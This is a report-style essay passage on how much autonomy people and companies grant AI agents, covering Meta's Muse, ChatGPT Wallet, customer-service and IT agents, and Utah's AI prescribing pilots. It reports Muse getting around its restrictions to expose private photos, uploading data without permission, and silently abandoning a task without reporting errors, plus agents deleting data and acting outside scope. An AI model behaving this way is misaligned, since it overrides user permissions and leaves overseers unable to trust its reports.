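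Such conditions were less common than Wheeler and colleagues' emphasis on bounded autonomy suggests. People explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a human in only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable written answers, while in 48% they asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the finished work. The question didn't mention approval, so more people might have asked for it if prompted. It also went only to respondents who wanted the AI to do at least part of the task.

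Trust in the AI had the strongest link with the wish to delegate. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, went with a preference for about 0.47 points more automation, or 1.9 points across the whole scale. Expected savings and worries about losing personal fulfilment had much smaller effects, in opposite directions, of about 0.3 points each across their full scales. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted more of it automated.

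The importance of trust is hard to interpret because asking people how much they trust an AI to do a task is close to asking how much of it they would let the AI do. Trust may also depend on whether people think they could catch and fix a mistake, which Wheeler and colleagues didn't measure. The privacy result is also a problem for the claim that reversibility predicts how much people delegate. Leaks are irreversible, so people who worry about them should delegate less, but privacy concern had no detectable effect once the analysis accounted for trust and the other factors. If worried people also trusted the AI less, adjusting for trust could have hidden the effect.

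Irreversibility is a weaker explanation for the low score for mental health. The scenarios included keeping a journal and looking for ways to cope with stress, and a person could read and discard whatever the AI wrote. Yet in 31.8% of mental health responses, the highest share of any area, people wanted the AI to do none of the task. Many people presumably keep a journal for the sake of writing it, so being able to delete an AI's version gives them no reason to want one.

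## Meta's Muse and ChatGPT Wallet, agents that shop with approval and refunds

OpenClaw's users had to arrange most of their own protection. Meta modelled a personal agent, Muse, on OpenClaw but built in approvals, access limits and cover for returns. It released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. OpenAI followed on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay by card once the user has approved a purchase. If buyers grant autonomy where they can check and undo an agent's work, these safeguards should make them more willing to let an agent shop.

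Muse did attract shoppers quickly. But it was also free, and it still asks before it buys anything.

### How Muse buys something

A user might ask Muse for a winter coat under $250. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent works on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre that holds the agent, its browser and the user's data, and that no other person's agent can reach. Muse can search shops, fill in forms and keep working after the user closes the app. Sentinel, a separate agent on the same machine, must allow anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* explains that Sentinel distinguishes reading from writing. Looking at a page of coats therefore presumably faces a lighter check than submitting an order.

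Muse asks the user before it pays. It can then use Link, Stripe's payment service, which generates a single-use card number that hides the real one. After the purchase, Link's protections include free cover for lost or damaged items and for price drops, free returns, and a return guarantee on eligible purchases.

| Feature | Type of protection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate virtual machine | Loss cap | Muse can still reach any account the user connects |
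| Choice of apps and permissions | Loss cap | Muse can make mistakes within the permissions |
| Sentinel | Advance check by software | Sentinel may allow something the user would have refused |
| Approval before purchases and emails | Advance check by the user | The user may approve without looking closely |
| One-time card | Loss cap | The approved purchase can still be the wrong one |
| Record of what Muse has done and plans to do | Mostly an after-the-fact check | Somebody has to read it |
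| Returns without a fee | Reversal, for goods that can go back | The buyer may have needed the goods sooner |
| Cover for loss, damage and price drops | Compensation | It doesn't apply when Muse chooses badly |

A return comes closer to reversal than a plain refund, because the goods go back as well as the money. It still doesn't help someone who needed a coat by Saturday. The return guarantee presumably pays the buyer when a shop refuses to take something back, which would be compensation rather than reversal.

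Most of the cover has little to do with autonomy, since couriers lose parcels and shops cut prices just as often when people order by hand. If Muse picks the wrong size, only the return terms help, and those are hard to apply if it books a plane ticket for the wrong day. The user's approval remains the main protection for travel bookings and for emails, which can't be taken back once sent.

As with Operator, approving a purchase doesn't reveal any better offers the agent passed over. This matters more with Muse because Meta will have a financial interest in the choice. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. An agent could favour shops that pay higher fees and still have every purchase approved, since each coat would be exactly as described.

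### How many people shop with it

On Meta's earnings call of 21 October, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse. According to Osmonbekov, he also said that a quarter of them used it daily, shopping was the most common use and the average purchase exceeded $200. In the first week, Meta had to work with Stripe to raise credit limits because people were buying more than either company had expected.

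News outlets disagree about what "a quarter" refers to. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* reports separately that roughly a quarter of users use Muse daily and that over 25% have shopped with it. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* combines shopping and spending, reporting that more than a quarter of users average purchases above $200. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, counts the shoppers as a share of weekly users instead of everyone who set Muse up. The daily-use and shopping figures are most plausibly separate, but it is unclear which group the shoppers are a quarter of.

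A quarter of ten million is 2.5 million shoppers. About three weeks before the call, The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported from internal data that more than four million people used Muse in some way each week, and a quarter of that is about one million. Weekly use had probably grown by the time of the call, so the true number of shoppers may lie between these two figures.

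Even one $200 purchase each would total between $200 million and $500 million in six weeks. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that the research company eMarketer forecast $1.44 billion for all American online retail sales that agents complete from start to finish in 2026. The comparison is loose because Muse's total may include travel and Canadian purchases, but people are evidently doing more than making small trial purchases. The typical purchase may still be well under $200, because a few laptops or flights can raise the average.

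It is less clear whether people will keep using Muse. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimates Muse's 14-day retention at 23%, compared with an average of 16% for rivals such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to Marketing Brew. Most people who try Muse therefore don't stay with it for long. Daily use rose from about 250,000 people in mid-September to 1.8 million in early October, according to Banyan Hill, and would have reached 2.5 million by the call if it was a quarter of ten million. ChatGPT agent, by contrast, lost most of its users within months. But Muse was still gaining new users throughout this period, which can hide the loss of earlier ones. Zuckerberg also said that the earliest adopters' retention improved the longer they used Muse, but this is less encouraging than it sounds because the people still using any product after a month are mostly the ones who like it.

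None of these figures measures how often users rejected a purchase Muse proposed or returned something it bought. Those rates would show how many mistakes users caught at the approval step and how many they missed.

### What went wrong in testing

The most detailed evidence about errors comes from Meta employees' internal posts, some from the week of the launch. Reuters saw the posts and reported on them in a story that The Straits Times published as *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*. One employee found Muse so useful for arranging travel that they called it "the third participant" on their honeymoon. Others described Muse disconnecting without explanation and uploading sensitive information without permission. When one person asked it to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, it got around its restrictions and exposed the person's private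 iCloud photos.

Link's purchase protections don't cover a leaked photo. Sentinel is supposed to prevent such leaks. If it was running in these tests, it either allowed the uploads or failed to recognise what they were. Meta had already postponed the release from April to make Muse more secure. Vishal Shah, its vice-president of AI products, said that this work had brought the product up to the company's minimum requirements, but he didn't promise that there would be no mistakes.

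Another tester asked Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly. Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored other errors without reporting them. An approval prompt could not have caught this, because it appears only when the agent proposes an action. The user would find out when the tickets were gone, and a return policy doesn't help when nothing was bought.

Evidence from after the launch is thinner. A writer for The Information described a near miss in *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*, but one case can't show how often near misses happen. Some companies have restricted Muse's access over security concerns, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). Their caution fits the claim about reversibility well, because an employer gains little from making an employee's shopping easier and may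 lose confidential documents for good.

### ChatGPT Wallet and permission in advance

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, an earlier attempt to bring shopping into ChatGPT, which let people buy from participating shops without leaving a conversation. ChatGPT Wallet instead sends purchases through retailers' own checkouts. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and offers it first to adult American ChatGPT Pro subscribers through its always-on agents, called dots.

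The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that the user adds a card once, then before each purchase reviews the items, the total and the selected card and authorises the payment with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card details. Banks still screen the transaction for fraud. The shop still handles returns, and the user keeps the card's usual protection in eligible disputes, such as those over defective goods.

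The fingerprint shows who approved the purchase, which protects the user from thieves and from an agent that tries to approve its own orders. But it doesn't show that the person read the order. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command by pressing a key, and glancing at a phone is even easier.

Each approval also records what the user authorised the agent to buy. This record could help a user who was charged for something else, but it could hurt one who approved the wrong coat and later disputes the charge, because it would show that coat, its price and a matching fingerprint. A stronger check before purchase can therefore make compensation harder to get afterward. If the agent chose badly but the shop's goods were not at fault, the user would depend mainly on the shop's return policy.

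Neither Muse nor Wallet gives an agent much autonomy over spending. The agent can search alone for an hour, but it cannot buy anything without the user's approval. OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within limits on the amount, the category of goods or the period. That would replace the check on each purchase with a cap on losses.

The formula suggests where users should want this first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent orders coats at $220 each, sending a wrong one back costs the buyer $10 in trouble, and the buyer notices 95% of mistakes on opening the parcel. Each mistake then costs an average of

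0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 220 = $20.50

If an approval takes $1 worth of attention and catches 90% of mistakes, it is worthwhile for a returnable item only when the agent gets more than about one order in 18 wrong. For a non-refundable ticket at the same price, the threshold is about one in 200. Users who reason this way should stop approving returnable goods long before they stop approving tickets. Limits by category would let them do so, and OpenAI could see which categories they chose.

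### Shops that cap or block agents

Walmart already lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday. If the cap applies to each order, even $200 would be too low for the average Muse purchase, but it would cover many grocery orders. A cap suits grocery shopping well because customers know their largest possible loss in advance and don't have to check every item.

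Amazon has blocked Muse from its retail site, where many people who shop with AI complete their purchases. PYMNTS, which researches payments and consumer finance, surveyed 2,191 American consumers in August 2026. Among those who reported a recent purchase made with AI's help, 59.7% had completed the latest one on Amazon. Muse users can't have the agent order from Amazon even if they would happily let it, so the absence of those orders is not evidence about trust or refunds.

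Amazon has commercial reasons to keep agents away. It earned $20 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, and Digiday notes that this business could suffer if agents choose products and fewer shoppers see paid listings. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, acknowledged that some businesses would hesitate to give up their relationship with customers. Meta is working with Walmart and the e-commerce company Shopify on a standard for how people's agents deal securely with businesses' agents.

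OpenAI warns that some websites may block Wallet purchases unintentionally, and that fraud systems may decline or cancel legitimate ones. It is working with payment and fraud-prevention companies on the problem. The rival explanation, that limited access holds agents back, therefore has more support in shopping than in coding, where the agent mostly works on files the programmer already controls.

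### What shoppers say they would allow

Consumers seem far more reluctant in surveys than Muse's growth suggests. In 2026, the identity-management company Okta asked consumers how likely they were to let an AI agent complete a purchase they hadn't reviewed. Digiday reports that 31% said they were likely to and 67% said they were unlikely to, including 41% who would not do it at all. Among early adopters, however, 62% would let an agent buy without their review.

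These answers are consistent with what Muse's users do, because Okta asked about purchases without review and Muse asks for approval. Muse could also grow many times over without persuading anyone who told Okta they were unwilling. Even 2.5 million shoppers would be only about 1% of the 262 million American consumers that the PYMNTS survey represents, while Okta's 31% would be about 81 million.

The early adopters' answers are harder to interpret. These shoppers may have learned from experience that agents are reliable, or they may have started early because they were already trusting. If they learned it from experience, the majority's reluctance should fade as more people try agents. But Muse may run out of willing shoppers sooner than its first six weeks suggest if its early users were simply more trusting than most.

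The PYMNTS survey bears more directly on reversibility. Respondents chose where an autonomous assistant should buy an item that three types of seller offered on the same terms, including returns. A large online marketplace was the most popular choice, at 40.2%, while 21.8% would let the assistant choose. In a related exercise, people cited reliable returns as one reason for their preferences, even though the scenario made returns identical. They evidently relied more on past experience than on the stated policy to judge how easily they could undo a purchase, so a new guarantee from Link may take time to change behaviour.

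PYMNTS also asked people who favoured a marketplace what would persuade them to buy directly from a brand or store. A lower price or an exclusive discount appealed to 53.9%, equally easy returns to 35.2%, and an AI assistant that would handle the checkout to only 12.1%. Returns matter to these shoppers, though less than price does, and few seem to want automatic payment. Eric Schmitt, a Gartner analyst, told Marketing Brew that many consumers enjoy shopping. For them the benefit *B* is small, even when refunds are good.

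### Protections, price and reach

Buyers took up Muse after Meta supplied checks and refunds, as the claim predicts. Shopping, where Muse's protections are most complete, became its most common use, which also supports the claim. Perplexity's browser Comet offers a partial comparison. It had no approval gates in 2025, and 5% or less of its users' requests about goods included a purchase. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Comet's figure counts requests and Muse's counts people. Someone who makes fifty requests and buys one coat counts as a shopper in Muse's figure but adds very little to Comet's.

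ChatGPT agent is a problem for this explanation, because its users left even though it also asked permission before every purchase and they could already return goods to shops and dispute card charges. Muse adds Sentinel, the one-time card and Link's cover, but it seems unlikely that most of its users chose it after comparing these protections.

Muse and ChatGPT agent differ much more in price and reach. ChatGPT agent was only for paying subscribers and limited their monthly requests. Muse is free for most users, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month for people who want more, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. It also works inside WhatsApp, and Meta (2026) reported that an average of 3.64 billion people used its apps each day in September. Models had also become much better at using computers since Operator came out.

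Muse is free partly because Meta is subsidizing it. It is expensive to run, and Global News reports that Zuckerberg told analysts Meta was not charging everyone from the start because it wanted to build a network of people and businesses first. Ten million free set-ups don't show how many people would pay for a shopping agent. OpenAI's dots will provide some evidence on this because they offer similar approvals, but only to high-paying users, as The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result* notes. If few people use Wallet, price will be only one possible reason, because those subscribers also have to find shops whose systems accept it.

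Price and reach probably explain most of the set-ups. They explain the spending less convincingly, because a free app can attract millions of people who never trust it with a card. The approval step may well have made buyers comfortable, given how many consumers told Okta they wouldn't skip it. But Muse's users couldn't let it buy without asking, so we can't tell from their purchases how many would have done so.

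## Customer service and IT operations agents in companies

A company that puts an agent in charge of customer complaints decides for itself what the agent may do without approval, whereas Muse has to ask before it buys anything. The company may let the agent answer thousands of people a day without an employee reading the replies, although it is hard to tell whether the replies are good. EY (2026) surveyed 1,754 senior leaders of businesses and public bodies that use agents, and 60% said they used them for customer-facing tasks. That would be surprising if buyers granted autonomy only where they could check an agent's work.

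### How an agent handles a complaint

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent confirms who the customer is, finds the order and checks the shop's returns policy. It decides what the shop owes, issues a refund or orders a replacement, tells the customer and closes the case. If the complaint doesn't fit any policy, or the customer asks for a person, the agent passes the case to an employee.

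The company decides which of these steps the agent may take alone. It might let the agent answer questions and refund up to $50, but require an employee's approval for larger refunds. The limit caps the loss on each case, but 1,000 mistaken refunds of $50 would cost $50,000, so a careful company would also cap the daily total.

A refund limit keeps the company from paying too much, but it doesn't protect a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses. The company has little reason to require approval for refusals, since they have no immediate cost to it.

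For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had built agents for real users and collected survey answers about 86 agents in production or pilot use. The teams placed especially tight limits on agents that dealt with outsiders. These agents searched only chosen sets of documents, followed a fixed order of steps and needed a person's approval at critical points. Pan and colleagues suggest that customer support needs judgement that simple automatic checks can't capture. For example, a program can't easily tell whether a customer deserved a refund, even if it can confirm that the money went to the right card.

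### Paying for each resolved case

Some suppliers charge for each case their agent resolves, instead of for each message or month. This gives the buyer something to count and moves some of the risk to the supplier, which earns nothing when the agent passes the customer to an employee. But the contract has to define "resolved", and often only the customer knows whether the problem has gone away. Many customers won't say, so a contract may count a case as resolved if the customer doesn't reply.

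Suppose a shop pays $1 for each complaint its AI agent handles without the customer asking for a person or writing again within three days. Out of 1,000 complaints, the agent passes 350 to employees, and another 50 customers write again. The shop pays $600 for the remaining 600, whether or not the customers got what they were owed. Perhaps 480 did, while 80 gave up and 40 believed a wrong answer.

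Counting the conversations that never reach an employee is quick and easy but unreliable, so it makes the work look more verifiable than it is. It also gives the supplier a reason to make employees hard to reach, because a customer who tries to reach one and gives up is counted as a success.

The shop could check the quality of its service at little expense instead of relying only on the supplier's count. If employees reread a random 200 of the 600 closed cases, they could estimate the share that went wrong to within about six percentage points. This wouldn't help a badly treated customer among the other 400, but it would give the shop a meaningful track record. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed similarly use a second AI model to score each of the agent's responses, and have experts review the doubtful ones along with a random sample of the others.

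### Klarna's expansion and partial retreat

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, was an early and enthusiastic buyer. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, with an average resolution time of under two minutes, according to CX Dive. Klarna also said that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time employees.

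In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when organising the work and that the result was "lower quality", Fortune (2025) reported. He promised that customers could always reach a human, and Klarna began a pilot to recruit people for customer service.

Klarna's retreat from AI was smaller than it sounded. The assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, the same share as in its first month, according to CX Dive. One purpose of the new recruitment was to replace thousands of outsourced workers, so many of the recruits would take over from other people rather than from the AI. CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* describes the change as an adjustment. By early 2026, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees, according to *Klarna Monetizes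 Premium Human Support*, a note from the investment research company Sacra. Sacra says the AI answers easy questions while people provide a premium service.

Klarna could measure speed from the first day, but more than a year passed before Siemiatkowski publicly described a problem with quality, as we would expect if quality is hard to verify. But that difficulty didn't stop Klarna from automating most of its chats at the start, and finding the problem didn't make it reduce the AI's share. Labour costs explain both decisions better than verifiability does.

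The most relevant quality figure Klarna has given is a 25% drop in repeat issues since launch. It is more informative than a count of closed chats, because a customer who comes back with the same problem evidently didn't get it solved the first time. But repeat issues could also drop because more customers gave up.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, though it linked to a page stating that the airline didn't accept requests after travel. Moffatt booked two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for a partial refund six days after the chat, but Air Canada refused.

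An Air Canada employee admitted in February 2023 that the airline's chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02.

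The chatbot only answered questions, so it wasn't an agent in the sense used here, but an agent's wrong answer would raise the same problem. Moffatt got a clear answer and went away satisfied, so the chat would have counted as resolved under the three-day rule in the earlier example. Only an employee who knew the policy and read the transcript could have caught the mistake in time.

The order compensated Moffatt 15 months after the first request, and obtaining it took persistence that few people would show over a few hundred dollars. If one misled customer in twenty pursues a claim and wins the same amount, the airline pays an average of about C$41 per wrong answer, while each of the other nineteen customers is C$650 worse off. The airline may gain from the mistake, because the tribunal accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at short notice at the full fare.

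Like the travel agency in the earlier example, a company has little financial reason to look for errors when its customers bear most of the losses. Bad publicity and lost customers add to the company's own losses, but only when customers realise that the answer was wrong. Companies' willingness to let agents handle complaints is therefore poor evidence that the work is verifiable or reversible, because they may be willing only because most of the losses from mistakes fall on others.

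### What agents do in IT operations

IT operations is the work of keeping an organisation's computers, networks and programs running. The company itself bears more of the losses from an agent's mistakes than it does in customer service, and much of the work is easier to check than the handling of a complaint. If a payment service stops responding, an agent can read the error log, restart the service and see within seconds whether it works again. If the agent cuts a suspicious laptop off from the network, an employee can reconnect it. Deleting data is more dangerous, and several coding agents have deleted their users' data.

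The software company Ivanti surveyed 1,500 IT professionals in six countries about their use of AI in IT operations. Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* (2026) reports that 52% had AI that by itself adjusted performance settings, 50% had AI that isolated risky devices, 47% had AI that restarted services and 46% had AI that applied software fixes. However, 55% would never rely on AI without human review in a high-severity incident, and 52% would never do so when telling executives or other stakeholders about an incident.

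These answers fit the claim fairly well. People can usually reverse the four routine actions, while a message to the chief executive is easy to read before it is sent but impossible to take back. High-severity incidents are harder to interpret, because fixing one may take only reversible steps. The stakes are high, and the incidents are presumably rare enough that review takes little time.

The agents that Pan and colleagues studied between April and November 2025 show how developers apply such limits. One IT agent could read data from live systems but not change them, so it wrote bug reports for engineers. Another recommended fixes, which engineers then carried out. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. Only one team let its agent explore without such a plan, and it confined the agent to a sandbox with rigorous automatic tests.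 That case supports the claim, since the agent with the most freedom also did work that was among the easiest to check and undo.

In the study's survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. These figures come from 60 systems, and many of the respondents probably came from the researchers' professional networks. The figures also measure how long an agent runs, not how much anyone checks its work. The person who intervenes can be the agent's user, so a customer service agent that looks up an order, replies and waits for the customer to write back would count as taking very few steps, even if no employee ever looks at its work. A low step count also doesn't limit the harm an agent can do, because it can delete a database in one step.

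Pan and colleagues found that developers limited the number of steps agents could take because of complex problems, unpredictable plans and slow responses. Irreversible actions were not among the main reasons, although developers did restrict agents' access partly to limit the harm from failures. The numbers are also a year old, and AI agents change quickly. There is little newer evidence from observed use outside coding, which dominated Anthropic's February 2026 study of tool calls.

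### Surveys that seem to disagree

Three surveys from autumn 2026 give very different impressions of how much companies let AI do alone. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes one from Illumio, a security company. Lagonsin (2026), in *Australian firms see AI IT gains but still demand oversight*, reports on one from Riverbed, which sells network and software monitoring tools. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* covers the third, which the research company Vanson Bourne ran for the consultancy Avanade.

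| Sponsor | Sample | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | 70% let AI decide or act alone in cases where, a year earlier, a person would have had to approve |
| Riverbed | 1,200 business decision-makers, IT leaders and technical specialists in seven countries | 77% said their organisation was hesitant to let AI make operational decisions without human approval |
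| Avanade | 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI, said it could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval |

If Illumio and Riverbed had surveyed the same organisations, at least 47% would have had to give both answers. A single IT director could truthfully give all three answers in the table. Suppose a company's agent takes 1,000 actions a month. It restarts failed services 300 times without approval, though an engineer had to approve each restart until last year, and it proposes 700 other changes that an engineer still approves.

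The surveys measured different things. Illumio's 70% includes any company that has dropped approval for at least one kind of action. Riverbed asked about hesitation, but a company that hesitates may still go ahead. Avanade's figure combines AI that follows set rules with AI that completes whole processes. The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* gives part of the breakdown for generative AI. Only 19% of respondents said it completed defined processes without routine approval, while 29% said their organisations required explicit approval before it acted. Avanade also asked about predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which often means programs that repeat fixed steps, and many of these systems aren't agents.

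Surveys that count decisions or focus on important work find more supervision. Dynatrace, another monitoring company, reports that people verify 69% of the decisions agents make, and that 13% of organisations use fully autonomous agents. HFS Research's *Market Impact Report* (2026) surveyed 505 executives and found that only 7% of their companies ran AI with high autonomy in critical workflows. Respondents to Riverbed's survey had automated an average of 19% of their IT operations.

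Acceptance of AI autonomy also varies with the respondent's role. When Darktrace asked security professionals about the teams that watch for attacks, 14% said AI could take some corrective actions there without a person. Among executives, the figure was 18%. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* reports that technical specialists in Riverbed's survey favoured supervision more than business and IT leaders did. The specialists may know about checks that the leaders have forgotten, or they may be protecting their own jobs.

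Some people use "autonomy" for work that still includes human approval. Cisco (2026) reports that 80% of its 1,396 respondents were ready for high or full AI autonomy on live networks, but their conditions for trusting it included approval gates and ways to override the AI. Only 24% endorsed full autonomy with no human oversight. The sponsors of these surveys all sell technology or advice to the companies they ask about, so they have reasons to report both rapid adoption and a worrying gap that they can fill.

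### Permission without the ability to check

Companies' answers about their ability to check agents' work are a bigger problem for the claim than the disagreement over approval. In Illumio's survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems accessed data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took. At least 21% must therefore have dropped some approvals without being able to audit every action. Roughly three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system without anyone checking its work.

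Auditing every action is a demanding standard, and a company may not care about a complete record of harmless searches. An audit also helps only if someone reads it in time to undo the damage. Many companies are slow to respond. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 65% of organisations reported an agent acting outside its intended scope, including 29% that reported measurable harm to the business. Only 32% could detect and contain such an action automatically within minutes, and 55% needed hours and manual work. In about 4%, a customer or outside partner was the first to notice a problem.

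The EY survey comes closest to a direct test of the claim. In the survey, 6% of organisations could monitor agents, detect their errors and recover from them across most or all of their agents. Of these organisations, 54% trusted agents to carry out financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the rest. For regulatory filings, the shares were 46% and 24%. Organisations that can detect agents' errors and recover from them seem to grant more autonomy, as the claim predicts.

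But the group with these abilities is small. If we apply both percentages to the whole sample, about nine in ten of the organisations that trust agents with financial transactions lack the full set of abilities. Some of them may have good controls on the few agents that handle money, and some may trust agents with transactions they have not delegated. Only 21% of all organisations said they had delegated initiating financial transactions, though 19% let agents sign and execute contracts, which are hard to undo without the other party's consent. The 6% may also be enthusiasts who rated both their controls and their agents highly. EY warns that its comparisons show correlation, not causation.

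Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio says companies put off restricting a new agent because it is hard to define what the agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the work that made it useful. They plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but they rarely do. In Illumio's survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

If Nandakumara is right, companies are more willing to give agents autonomy when they can check the agents' work, but they don't wait until they can. They may also overestimate how well they can check it, as the gap between 84% and 49% suggests. A company that can't see its agents' mistakes will record few of them, and may then drop more approvals because the record looks clean.

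## AI prescribing in Utah

A pharmacy can cancel a prescription before the patient collects it, but no one can undo a dose the patient has taken. Many side effects fade once treatment stops, though the damage from a stroke or a birth defect can be permanent. Prescribing is also hard to check, because a patient's blood pressure can rise for months without symptoms. If buyers grant autonomy where they can check and undo an agent's work, prescribing should be among the last jobs they hand over.

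Utah has nevertheless begun to let AI do some prescribing. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that licenses a profession can together temporarily suspend particular rules for one company. An AI from the start-up Doctronic began processing prescription renewals in the winter of 2025–26, and one from Nolla Health began writing new prescriptions for acne on 5 October 2026. Utah set out beforehand how physicians would reduce their oversight, whereas many companies drop approvals before they can audit their agents.

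### Old prescriptions and new ones

A Doctronic patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The AI compares the details with records from Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If everything fits the guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. It may not prescribe a new drug or change a dose. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 eligible medicines, none of them controlled substances.

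A renewal usually carries less risk than a first prescription, since the patient has already taken the drug and would probably know about an allergy. Refusing a renewal can also do permanent harm, for example if a patient runs out of a blood thinner while waiting for an appointment and has a stroke. The list includes higher-risk drugs such as apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that can cause dangerous bleeding. The state has since removed butalbital, a headache drug, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

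Nolla's AI prescribes from a far shorter list. The user fills in a medical history and scans their face, and the AI scores the acne and picks a treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that it can choose from only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The state also rules out isotretinoin, a drug for deep and painful acne. Pharmacy Times' *FDA rolls back some requirements for isotretinoin containing treatments for acne* lists birth defects among its serious risks, and stopping the drug doesn't reverse them.

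The AI that can start a treatment, which is the bigger decision, therefore works with drugs where mistakes do less harm. Acne is also easier to check. Patients can see whether a cream is working, and Nolla follows up with them every week. By contrast, Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic's AI, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants a refill of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

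Utah made this choice deliberately. The office says it is less willing to test a use the more harm a wrong answer would do and "the harder that harm is to undo". In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), the office's director, Zach Boyd, gave a similar reason for allowing acne treatment, calling the condition very common and comparatively low-risk. This reasoning is very close to the claim about buyers, but here a regulator has made it a rule, so it doesn't show which uses patients would have accepted themselves.

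Acne creams are also an easy place to start. In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the over-the-counter sale of a gel combining two acne drugs to anyone aged 12 or over (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2026). If a 12-year-old can buy one acne treatment without a prescriber, letting an AI choose among similar ones for adults is a fairly small step.

### How physicians step back

Both pilots use staged release, in which an AI gains autonomy in steps that depend on its results so far.

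| Stage | Nolla, new acne prescriptions | Doctronic, renewals | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients | A physician approves every renewal until a group of medicines reaches 250 | Advance check |
| 2 | The AI prescribes for the next 400 patients, and physicians review its decisions weekly | The AI renews for the next 1,000 patients, and physicians review every decision afterward | After-the-fact check |
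| 3 | Physicians review at least 10% of prescriptions each month | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Track record |

The first stage lets the state learn how often the AI makes mistakes while physicians can still stop them. The state gets some of the benefit of waiting, and patients get treatment in the meantime.

In the second stage, an acne patient might use the wrong cream for a week before a physician notices, and would probably get sore skin. A week on the wrong dose of a blood thinner could cause a serious bleed. Reviewing decisions afterward therefore suits Nolla's list much better than Doctronic's full list. Pharmacists are the one remaining advance check, since they can see that a prescription came from an AI and can send it to a physician before they fill it.

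By the third stage, physicians don't review most prescriptions. If they sample 10%, they will miss about 90% of the AI's mistakes unless a patient or pharmacist complains, but the sample still gives the state an estimate of the error rate.

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that two physicians review each prescription in the first stage of Nolla's pilot. To advance, the AI has to agree with them at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", the cases it must not treat by itself. Doctronic's original agreement named measures such as the rate of agreement but set no thresholds for them. It also moved the AI to the second stage after 250 patients in total, even if hardly any of them took a blood thinner. The state now counts each group of medicines separately.

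The state can withdraw the AI's autonomy much more easily than a patient can reverse the effects of a dose. In the acne pilot, Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then resume approving every prescription.

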